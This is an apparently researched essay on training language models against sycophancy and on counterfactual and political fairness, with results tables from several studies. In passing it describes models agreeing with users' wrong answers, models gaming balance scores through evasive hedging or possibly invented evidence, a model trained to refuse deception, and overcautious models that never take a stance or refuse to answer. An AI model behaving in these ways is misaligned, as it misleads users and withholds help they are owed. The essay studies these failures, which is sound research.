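Consistency training spreads whatever behaviour its targets contain. If it worked perfectly, the model would agree with users' wrong answers as often as its training targets do. Sycophancy would therefore fall if the targets agreed less often than the original model, and rise if they agreed more often. Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary assistants and took the targets from prompts without a hint. These targets could match a wrong hint only by mistake, so they rarely did. Africa and Mani started from models that already agreed with users, and they say their results differed from the earlier findings because these models' targets were often sycophantic too.

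That explanation fits the five labelling methods well. They train a model to agree with itself across samples, drafts or formats, but none of them compares a prompt with and without the user's answer. A model that follows the rule "confirm the answer" can pass these consistency tests as easily as one that follows "check the answer". A transformation can't distinguish two rules that agree on it, as with the essays in different typefaces.

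This explanation works less well for BCT and ACT. Africa and Mani's example of a clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which gives the model no opinion to agree with. Damage to the models' abilities could explain the increase instead. For BCT, the share of runs that improved was also not significantly different from half, so ACT's increase is the one that most needs explaining.

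The starting model also made a large difference. With the five labelling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained before the experiment, but fell by 0.2 points in versions already trained as assistants. The favourable studies used assistants, so their results don't conflict with these.

Developers can check the targets before training. For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model already handled safely in their clean form. For questions with known answers, developers could discard wrong targets, but this would require some of the labels that consistency training was supposed to make unnecessary. Africa and Mani recommend first reducing sycophancy by other means, then retesting the model after consistency training.

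## Whether such a model can still use a correct hint

Users are sometimes right. Suppose a model would answer B, the user says "I think it's C", and C is correct. A model that has learned to resist hints may stick with B. At least two rules fit training on wrong hints alone, and they part when the hint is right:

| Situation | "Ignore the user" | "Weigh what the user says" |
|---|---|---|
| The model is confident and right, the user is wrong | keep the answer | keep the answer |
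| The model is unsure and wrong, the user is right | keep the answer | switch |

Bayes' rule makes the second rule precise. Take a question with two possible answers, and let p be the probability that the model gives to its own. A user who is right with probability r names the other one. The odds on the model's answer become

p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

which is below 1 exactly when r > p. The model should switch if the user is more reliable than the model is confident. A hint that is right half the time should change nothing.

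### Correct hints lose influence too

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods from the previous section: BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT. Each method used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's suggestion, and 239 of the suggestions were correct. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The researchers wrote down their main predictions before running each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them.

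Harmful-cue following is how often a wrong hint changes a right answer to a wrong one, and helpful-cue following is how often a correct hint changes a wrong answer to a right one. In Gemma, BCT lowered harmful-cue following by 30.4 percentage points and helpful-cue following by 38.4, so the ratio of the helpful drop to the harmful drop was 1.26. A method counted as selective if this ratio was 0.5 or less. The table gives this ratio and the percentage of harmful-cue following that each method removed at four positions in the prompt.

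| Model and method | Helpful drop ÷ harmful drop | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 1.26 | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 1.23 | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 1.32 | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 1.10 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 3.55 | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
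| Llama, ACT | 1.33 | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, AttCT | 1.36 | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama, RMCT | 1.24 | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

The ratio for Llama with BCT is high, at 3.55, because BCT barely lowered harmful-cue following overall. The other ratios slightly overstate the loss because the models followed correct hints more often to begin with, so that rate had more room to drop. Dividing each drop by its starting rate gives ratios between 0.84 and 1.06, so the effect is still far from selective.

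A fairer comparison uses the same questions for both kinds of hint. With the hint before the options, Gemma before ACT followed a correct hint on 66% of the questions it got wrong, and a hint for another wrong option on 58%. After ACT, it followed them on 9% and 4%. The predictions did not cover the ratios or this comparison, but the prediction that every method would reduce the effect of correct hints held in every run.

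How much the loss matters depends on how often users are right. Suppose Gemma gets 45% of questions right on its own, about its actual rate, and users are right with probability r whether or not Gemma knows the answer. BCT then gains 0.45 × (1 − r) × 30.4 points of accuracy from wrong hints and loses 0.55 × r × 38.4 points from correct ones. These are equal when r is about 39%. If users are right more often than that, the model would do better without the training. For a model that gets 90% right, the same drops give a break-even point of about 88%, so a knowledgeable model loses much less by ignoring users.

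### Hints in other places

Moving a hint within the prompt is another symmetry, but the hint appeared in only one position in this training data. Most of the methods worked well when the hint came before the answer options. When it came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of harmful-cue following, and BCT made Llama follow wrong hints more often than it did before training.

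Hints placed after the options were also stronger to start with. The original Gemma followed 88% of wrong hints placed there, compared with 49% of those placed before the options. But when Gupta and colleagues compared only hints of similar initial strength, ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the effect of hints before the options and 17% of the effect of hints after them.

RMCT's effect on Llama depended least on where the hint appeared. Gemma trained with RMCT had come to answer D on 54% of test questions without a hint. A model that answers D whatever the user suggests will appear to resist every hint for another letter, which can make RMCT seem to work across positions on Gemma too. Under a stricter count that allows for this, RMCT on Gemma removed only 18% of the hint's effect when the hint came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end.

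The original BCT recipe varies the hint's position, but Gupta and colleagues put every hint first because ACT's loss covers only the text after the hint. When they spread BCT's training hints over all four positions, the reduction for hints at the end rose from 18% to 93% on Gemma, and on Llama a 21% increase became a 55% reduction. Adding the missing versions helped here, as it did with the rotated digits. But it also halved the effect for hints at the front on Llama, and correct hints lost even more influence on both models.

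### The heads that carry the hint

Earlier work had identified a few attention heads through which a hint affects the answer. Some attend to the suggested letter, and others pass on its effect. If training had removed this circuit, the remaining errors would no longer depend on it. When a hint still misled a trained model, Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to their values on the same prompt without the hint. This corrected 84% to 91% of the errors in Gemma, compared with 82% in the original model, and 60% to 81% in Llama, compared with 65%. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

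For ACT and AttCT, most of the change seems to be in the layers before the circuit. The researchers copied attention weights from the trained model into the original one, one block of layers at a time. Copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. Training apparently weakened the signal that reaches the circuit, whether or not the hint was right.

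A model needs some circuit like the surviving one to use a correct hint, so its survival is not necessarily a defect. Later training might easily strengthen the circuit's signal again. A short round of fine-tuning on harmless instructions made every trained model follow hints more, but it had a similar effect on the original models.

### Why the targets favour ignoring the user

All four methods compare the model with itself on the prompt without the hint, so their loss is lowest when the hint makes no difference. None of them refers to the correct answer.

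The 239 correct hints therefore did not teach the models to use correct hints. In 144 of these examples for Gemma and 114 for Llama, the model had answered wrongly without the hint, and BCT trained it to repeat that wrong answer after the user had supplied the right one. These examples are inconsistent with the rule "weigh what the user says".

To let the model still use correct hints, Gupta and colleagues tried two ways of making the target depend on whether the hint is right. One variant of BCT shifted the model's own answer probabilities toward the suggested answer, as if the hint were right with probability r, and sampled the target from the adjusted probabilities. With four options and r = 0.8, this multiplies the odds of the suggested answer against any other by 0.8 ÷ (0.2/3) = 12. If the model originally gives its preferred answer 60% and the suggested one 10%, the target is the suggested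 answer 57% of the time. But only a fifth of the training hints were correct, so many targets would have followed incorrect hints.

The other variant used the answer key. It kept correct targets, replaced wrong ones when the hint was right, and dropped the remaining questions.

| BCT targets (Gemma) | Harmful drop (points) | Helpful drop (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer without the hint | 30.4 | 38.4 | 1.26 |
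| Shifted toward the hint, r = 0.8 | 19.1 | 27.6 | 1.45 |
| Checked against the answer key | 22.9 | 24.3 | 1.06 |

Both variants mostly weakened the whole effect, and on Llama neither clearly reduced harmful-cue following. The failure with the answer key is more surprising because its targets were always right. A likely reason is that nothing in "I believe the answer is B" shows whether B is correct. The model has to compare B with what it knows, and without hints these models got only about half of the training questions right. A more knowledgeable model might learn to be selective from the same targets, but this is untested.

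### Side effects in larger models

Results from two small models that answer with single letters are limited evidence about current assistants. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, trained two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters to answer honestly when an instruction rewarded deception. When the training targets came from prompts without the instruction, as in BCT, deception nearly disappeared, but the models also became worse at following harmless instructions and keeping secrets when asked. Tang and Khanna call this "context blindness". They largely avoided it by writing target reasoning that acknowledged the pressure to deceive before declining to act on it, and by adding examples in which the model should follow its instructions.

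*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how much models were influenced by users and by sources described as trustworthy, such as experts and textbooks. On half of the test questions, the model first answered incorrectly and the user or source then gave the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus far ahead, even though Opus also passed up many useful corrections.

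The two models may differ only in how firmly they hold their answers. But instructing a given model to be less sycophantic also made it follow trustworthy sources less, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87 across the leading models tested. Shapira and colleagues then zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in two small open models. The models became less sycophantic and accepted fewer valid corrections, while their general abilities changed little.

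### Training on good and bad persuasion

Training can also include cases in which the model should give way. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small language models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored higher if it gave the correct answer or led to more correct answers later. Preference training on pairs of replies then taught models to keep correct answers, to give up wrong ones, or both. The table shows the percentage of correct responses on new debates, half of which required the model to keep a correct answer and half to give up a wrong one.

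| Training | Llama 8B, resisting a wrong answer | Llama 8B, accepting a correct one | Llama 70B, resisting a wrong answer | Llama 70B, accepting a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Both | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training on resistance alone almost eliminated the 70B model's ability to accept a correction. It also did not make the model more resistant on average, partly because some runs produced a model that refused to answer. Training on both resisting and accepting corrections gave the best result in every column. The challenge "I don't think so. Are you sure?" cut the original 70B model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1% but left the accuracy of the model trained on both at about 73%.

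The probabilities that the balanced 8B model gave to its own answer and to the proposed one were enough for Stengel-Eskin and colleagues to predict with 96% accuracy whether it would change its answer. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model seems to judge whether a proposed answer is plausible, which works well when it can recognise a correct answer that it failed to produce. This would be less useful when a user knows something the model cannot check, such as what happened at work that morning.

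Later results for two-sided training are less favourable. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason, to correct a wrong answer when shown evidence, or to do both. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B only to keep correct answers made it give in to objections 32.9 points less often. But the model also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when shown a reference note, and 48.9 points less often when the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion. Training on both behaviours removed this loss and kept most of the added resistance. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, joint training did not improve both behaviours.

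The trade-off does not always occur. On questions about obscure people and things, training Llama only to resist objections also made it better at using evidence. Where the trade-off does occur, one reason may be that some of the same neurons contribute to both giving in and using evidence. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to giving in were also among the 50 that contributed most to using evidence, depending on the model.

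Balanced data can also lead a model to ignore hints. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on two-option questions with a made-up majority opinion, such as "90% of people choose X". When the majority was always wrong in training, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to distrust it, and the share of answers that stayed the same after a correct majority opinion was added fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. When the majority was right half the time, that share stayed at 89.7%, and accuracy under a wrong majority rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. Balanced training thus prevents a third rule, "do the opposite of what the hint says". But because r is ½ by design, the best policy is still to ignore the majority, as Wang and colleagues intend.

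### Showing how reliable the source is

A model can learn to weigh a source only if the correct response in training depends on how reliable the source is. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to resist bare pressure and to accept testimony, without examples that distinguished good testimony from bad. As they gave more weight to accepting testimony, the model's rate of following reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, while its rate of rejecting uninformative ones fell from 85% to 0%. Before training, the model followed reliable sources 67% of the time and rejected uninformative ones 52% of the time, so this training damaged an ability it already had.

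They then wrote examples in which the source states its own reliability r, and the model should switch to the source's answer only if r is greater than p, the model's confidence in its own answer. A source that is right 75% of the time should change the model's answer if the model is 70% confident, but not if it is 80% confident. Preference training raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%. The reliability at which the model switched also rose with its confidence in its own answer. Training the model to imitate the correct responses gave only 50%, which may help explain why BCT with the answer key failed, since BCT also works by imitation.

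The model did almost as well (80%) without matched pairs, when the examples that called for switching the answer used different questions from those that called for keeping it. The range of reliabilities and confidence levels seems to have mattered more here than the close contrast of a sensitivity pair.

The trained model relied on what the source said about its own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted the source's claim, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. A dishonest source could exploit this, and most users do not state their reliability. *Resist and Update* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, adjusts the model's internal activity as it answers instead of changing its training. The adjustment moves that activity toward what the model would have reported without the pressure. According to the paper, this helps the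 model resist pressure while still responding to evidence.

### Tests for over-correction

If the test contains only wrong hints, a model that ignores all users gets a perfect score. Developers should therefore include correct hints on questions the model gets wrong, preferably alongside wrong hints on the same questions. Some of the correct hints should come with evidence, because an unsupported guess may deserve little weight. It also helps to check how often the model gives each letter without a hint, since a preference for D can look like resistance to wrong hints.

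The hint should appear in several places, including after the model has answered, because training that stops a model from deferring to claims in the prompt may not stop it from dropping its answer when someone objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that these are separate problems in a study of 13 open checkpoints. Before any assistant training, models already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave a professor more weight than an unreliable source. They largely did not drop an answer after a bare objection at that stage, but every later checkpoint did.

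New wordings are a fairly easy test. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, unfamiliar phrasings of a suggestion before the options lost about as much influence as phrasings from the training family. New types of cue are a harder test. After BCT, Llama followed five new types as often on average as before, about 42% of the time, but for prompts that argued for a wrong option the rate rose from 51% to 74%. Reports should also state what "held-out" means. For example, AttCT's near-complete success on held-out questions came from new questions with cue wordings that the model had seen in training.

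## Swapping the group or the political side in a request

The group of people or political side that a request mentions often shouldn't affect the answer, just as a user's hint often shouldn't. A program can swap many of these mentions automatically, much as it can move a coin in a game, but the swap sometimes changes the right answer.

### Gendered words

In coreference resolution, a program works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse thanked the carpenter because he had fixed the door", "he" is the carpenter. "She" would also be the carpenter, so swapping the pronoun's gender is a symmetry. For *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), Zhao, Wang and colleagues wrote 3,160 sentences of this kind about 40 occupations. In half of them, the pronoun matches the gender that dominates the occupation it refers to. All three programs they tested did better on that half.

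The standard training text was partly responsible, because over 80% of the people it referred to with gendered pronouns were male. Zhao and colleagues replaced names with codes such as "E1" and made a copy of the text with the genders reversed, so that "she" became "he" and "mother" became "father". They retrained two of the programs on both versions. The table shows the gap between the neural program's scores on stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, in points of F1 (an accuracy score out of 100).

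| Changes to the training | Gap when only world knowledge helps | Gap when grammar helps too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Names replaced | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Names replaced, less biased word representations | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Names replaced, swapped copies | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| All three | 1.1 | 2.1 |

On a separate test set, all three changes together cut the gap from 27.2 to 2.1 on sentences that required world knowledge, and from 11.3 to 0.4 on sentences where grammar also helped. Training had largely removed the program's reliance on the stereotype, but it had taught the program little about the intended rule, and overall performance did not improve. On the world-knowledge sentences, the score rose from 47.7 to 60.3 when the pronoun went against the stereotype and fell from 74.9 to 62.4 when it fitted, so the average stayed at 61.3. On the sentences where grammar also helped, nearly all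 of the narrowing came from a lower score on stereotyped sentences.

### When the swap should change the answer

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier that estimates whether an online comment is toxic. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Those scores should be equal. But "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so the scores for that pair should differ. Garg and colleagues call pairs like the second one asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that forcing equal scores on them can harm the more vulnerable group.

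They compared three remedies. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds swapped comments with the original label. Pairing adds a penalty to the usual loss J for each comment x and its swapped version x′:

J + λ |g(x) − g(x′)|

where g is the classifier's score before conversion to a probability. The table shows the average difference in predicted toxicity when one identity term replaces another. The classifiers trained on swaps of 35 terms, and 12 single-word terms were among those held out.

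| Remedy | Non-toxic comments, training terms | Toxic comments, training terms | Non-toxic comments, new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
| Pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Pairing, non-toxic comments only (λ = 1) | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.095 |

The small gaps on toxic comments are a mixed result, because asymmetric counterfactuals are most common among those comments. The classifier with the strongest pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of them had an asymmetric counterfactual.

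Garg and colleagues had tried to avoid this by pairing only non-toxic comments, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. This happened because the pairing made the classifier's internal representations of identity terms more alike. Their average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical direction, rose from 0.25 in the original classifier to 0.81 after strong pairing on non-toxic comments alone. Once the network represents two words almost identically, it can hardly treat them differently in any comment, including the toxic ones, where the symmetry did harm. Words outside the training swaps kept their own representations, which may be why the gap for new terms barely changed, although the symmetry would have helped there.

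### Mirrored political requests

Political sides are harder to swap than single words. An essay praising Barack Obama shouldn't have the same content as one praising Ronald Reagan, but the two should be equally fair. The goal is therefore equivariance, which means that swapping the sides in the request should also swap them in the answer. No fixed operation turns the first essay into the second, though, so someone has to judge whether they correspond.

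Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Center for AI Safety, use language models as the judges in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They hand-picked 50 pairs of topics, such as Obama and Reagan, socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and used five templates, such as "Argue that [topic] is good", to turn these into 1,000 pairs of requests. When they asked GPT-5.5 for criticism of Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked the same about Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and criticized particular laws and movements. Either response might seem reasonable on its own, so a test that scores single responses, as OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* does, can miss the difference.

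Phan and colleagues use two measures. For Sentiment Consistency, the judge reads both responses together and looks for uneven framing, guided by a list of 38 techniques, such as loaded words or caveats that appear on only one side. It reports no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, the judge reads each response separately and rates how well it does what the user asked, on a scale from 0 to 2.

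Despite its name, the second measure averages the scores from both sides rather than comparing them. A model that scores 2 on every left-wing request and 1 on every right-wing request gets 75%, and so does a model that scores 2 on a random half of each side's requests and 1 on the rest. Only an average near the maximum guarantees that the model treats both sides almost equally. If the average is 95%, neither side can be below 90%, so the gap is at most 10 points.

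### Two shortcuts

A model can be consistent but evasive on political requests by answering every one with hedges and a survey of both sides. This gets a high score for balanced framing. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, scored 48.6% on Sentiment Consistency, higher than any newer model Phan and colleagues tested except their own, but only 24.4% on Helpfulness Consistency.

Rewarding helpfulness alone teaches the model the opposite shortcut of uncritically adopting the slant of each request, whichever side it favours. Every response is then helpful, but the reward doesn't prevent the model from arguing more skilfully or in stronger language for one side.

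Instructions can raise one kind of consistency while lowering the other. Anthropic's public instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 ask it to present the best case for a position and then end with opposing views. Adding these instructions raised Sentiment Consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered Helpfulness Consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%. Training for neutrality can have a similar drawback. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a model on responses that neither endorse nor criticise. The model learned never to take a stance, which led to what the paper calls "extremely undesirable behavior".

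### The two rewards

Political Consistency Training (PCT) mixes two kinds of prompt, about 500 of each, in one run of reinforcement learning. A language model selected the topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. "Tell me how good [a left- or right-wing position] is", or how bad, trains helpfulness. "Tell me about [topic]" trains balance. For a response y to prompt x, the reward is

r(y | x) = r_help(h) for the first kind, and r_bias(b) × r_aux(a) for the second

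Here h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 5. The reward r_help ranges from −4 to 2. An incoherent response gets −4, a refusal gets −2, and a response gets 2 if it argues the requested case with specific evidence, in a measured tone and with some awareness of the other side.

For the second kind of prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes two reference answers, called anchors, in the role of a covert left-wing and a covert right-wing activist. The judge, also Gemini 3.1 Pro, places the model's response between them on a scale b from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. It also scores from 0 to 2 whether the response reaches a real conclusion (a). Phan and colleagues multiply the two resulting rewards:

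| Response | r_bias | r_aux | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted, with a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, but sits on the fence | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced list of facts without any assessment | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the rewards gives the balanced list of facts a reward of 0, while adding them would give it 4, so the model isn't rewarded for uniform caution.

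PCT trains each answer towards a fixed target, and neither reward compares the answers to two mirrored prompts. The answers should still be consistent if the targets are fair to both sides. This approach differs from the consistency training used against hints.

### Results of the training

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They used GPT-5.5 to score the results so that the evaluation would not rely on the same judge as the training.

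| Model | Sentiment Consistency (%) | Helpfulness Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-14B after PCT | 61.5 | 95.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |

The small model improved on both measures at once, which the instructions for Claude had not achieved. It also improved on wordings absent from its training. On "Argue that …" requests, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.2% to 60.5%. Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher on those requests, at 71.0%, but only 18.0% on "Tell me how …" requests, the wording used in PCT. The trained model's lead over Grok therefore depends partly on familiar wording.

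The remaining bias is considerable. If slight bias earns half credit, a score of 61.5% means the judge found some unevenness in at least 38.5% of pairs. Three other judge models gave the trained model 45% to 60% on this measure and the original 17% to 23%, so the improvement doesn't depend on using GPT-5.5 as the judge. However, all the judges worked from the same list of techniques that guided the training, so they could agree with one another and still miss the same kinds of bias.

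### Transfer to other tests

One test measures how a model values people's lives by having it choose between outcomes for different numbers of people from different groups. The test calculates an exchange rate r from these choices. A rate of 1 means that the model values a life in one group the same as a life in the reference group. Phan and colleagues summarise a category by the average of |log₁₀ r|, so an average of 1 corresponds to a typical ratio of ten to one.

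| Category (reference group) | Distance before | Distance after | Typical ratio before | Typical ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (white people) | 1.58 | 0.52 | 38 | 3.3 |
| Political orientation (moderates) | 1.45 | 0.68 | 28 | 4.8 |
| Religion (atheists) | 0.42 | 0.29 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Public figures (the model itself) | 1.55 | 1.18 | 35 | 15 |

Before training, Qwen valued every other racial group far below white people. PCT narrowed this gap but did not close it. The training prompts did not involve comparing lives, so the change is evidence that PCT affected more than the tone of political essays. The reason for the change is unknown. Training may have made the model less sensitive to group labels in general, as pairing did in the toxicity classifier. That would be welcome when comparing the value of lives, but it could also lead the model to overlook cases where the group does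 matter. Testing it on asymmetric counterfactuals, where swapping the group should change the answer, would show whether it did.

The second test uses a benchmark from Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. A judge model checks whether the two responses have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. PCT raised Qwen's score from 82% to 98%, while the best of the other models that Phan and colleagues tested scored 91%. This is weaker evidence of broad transfer than the first test, because the benchmark is closer to the training and resembles the Helpfulness Consistency measure.

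In a third test, the model chose between pairs of US policy proposals. PCT moved it from −8.1 to −5.0 on an axis where Kamala Harris is at −9.6 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. The model became more centrist but still sided mostly with Democrats. Phan and colleagues note that the midpoint on an issue may not be the position most people would accept, and suggest that developers could aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly instead.

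### Does fairness require symmetry?

Anthropic's case for symmetry is that a model which argues better for one side, or refuses to engage with the other, fails to respect people's independence or help them form their own judgements. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. Phan and colleagues add that people rarely notice such bias, because each loaded word or one-sided caveat is defensible on its own.

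*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a testable definition of neutrality. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval of a response among people on two sides of an issue. The neutral response is the one with the smallest |s₁ − s₂| among responses that can't be improved for one side without becoming worse for the other. The second condition excludes an evasive answer that both sides dislike equally, much as PCT's second reward does. In a survey of 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, GPT-5.4's usual answers had an average approval of 0.72 on the liberal side and 0.60 on the conservative side. Answers with one paragraph for each side got 0.69 and 0.68.

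Those balanced answers ended with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. PCT's judge would probably class them as fence-sitting and score each at most 4 points out of 12. So two serious attempts to define political neutrality differ on whether a neutral answer should reach a verdict.

Stray and colleagues studied only disputes about values, asking, for example, whether people favour carbon taxes but not whether the climate is changing. The main objection to symmetry concerns questions of fact. If the evidence strongly favours one side, equal treatment gives the other side undeserved credit, which critics call false balance. *AI's Political Architecture* notes that critics raised the same concern about neutrality in the news. The Fairness Doctrine, a US rule from 1949, required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. Many people believe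 that broadcasters responded by avoiding such issues, which would be a human version of uniform caution.

Measurements of a chatbot's political bias depend on which questions are treated as having two sides. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* analysis that found ChatGPT presenting mostly left-leaning arguments. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* objects that some questions assigned the right a position that most Republicans reject, such as conquering territory for its resources. It also argues that on other questions, such as tariffs, the evidence favours the answer that the *Post* counted as left-leaning.

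The post's author repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and found that about 80% of its answers gave only left-leaning arguments, a share similar to the *Post*'s. The share was 62.0% without the 30-word limit and 34.0% without any of the *Post*'s instructions. It fell to 15.8% when the author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Even then, other models judged that 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least somewhat left, so the objection explains much, but not all, of the *Post*'s result.

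People on both sides of this argument have a point, because they are defending different symmetries. It is reasonable to ask a model to apply the same standards to each group or political side, but much less reasonable to ask for equally favourable answers, since the same standard can give different results.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, uses Wikipedia's standard of neutrality, under which an article presents significant views in proportion and avoids exaggerating fringe ones. Someone applying this standard still has to decide the right proportion. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) conclude that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that developers should try to approximate it.

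### Who decides what mirrors what

Each of the 50 test pairs rests on a judgement that two topics deserve similar treatment. That judgement is easy to accept for *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, but more doubtful for systemic racism and rugged individualism, or empathy and logic. If two topics differ in the harm they have caused or the evidence behind them, the pair is an asymmetric counterfactual, and a good model should treat them differently and so lose points. The judge's list of techniques includes false balance, but its scale gives the best score to "symmetric treatment of both topics".

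In training, language models make most of these choices. They select the political topics, describe the two sides and write the anchors that define the midpoint. The method is cheap because it needs no human labels. But Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the anchors are lopsided, the trained model learns a lopsided idea of balance, so they had a judge model check anchors from four possible sources. It judged the left and right versions distinct enough in 97.6% of Gemini's pairs but only 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. Nobody has yet tested anchors that people wrote and labelled. The topics also come from US and Western politics, and all the conversations have a single turn.

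Judge models can agree with each other and still be wrong. In Anthropic's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% in a similar comparison with human graders. Yet Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. PCT's helpfulness judge has a related weakness. It rewards specific statistics, dates and quotations but isn't told to check them, so a model could earn the reward by inventing evidence for a weak case.

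### Fairness or matching tone

At least two rules would score well under PCT's rewards: "apply the same standards to both sides" and "use the same tone for both sides". They lead to different answers when the evidence is much stronger on one side. In those cases, the reward for balance favours the same-tone rule, because the midpoint between the anchors always gets the best score.

Looking inside the model is unlikely to settle which rule it has learned. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its assistant training. The trained version wrote balanced text on all 84 test prompts, but a direction in its internal activity still separated Republican from Democratic language. Tam concludes that the model's neutrality is fragile, and earlier work had changed its stance by shifting its activity along that direction. But a fair model would also need to represent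 how partisans talk to present their best arguments. The study covers only one small model.

Behaviour is more informative, as long as the test varies the evidence as well as the side. For example, a prompt could describe an invented trial of a gun law and ask whether the law is a good idea. Different versions of the prompt would make the law stricter or looser than the current one, and have the trial find that it reduced or increased deaths.

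| Law | Deaths in the trial | "Same standards" | "Same tone" | "Favour the left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | fell | favourable | mixed | favourable |
| Stricter | rose | unfavourable | mixed | favourable |
| Looser | fell | favourable | mixed | unfavourable |
| Looser | rose | unfavourable | mixed | unfavourable |

Two prompts with different laws and the same result form an invariance pair, at least for the question of what the evidence supports, while two with the same law and different results form a sensitivity pair. A model that has learned fairness should change its verdict when the result changes, and by the same amount for both laws. A model that has only learned to match its tone will pass the invariance comparison and fail the sensitivity comparison. Nobody seems to have run such a test on a model trained with PCT.

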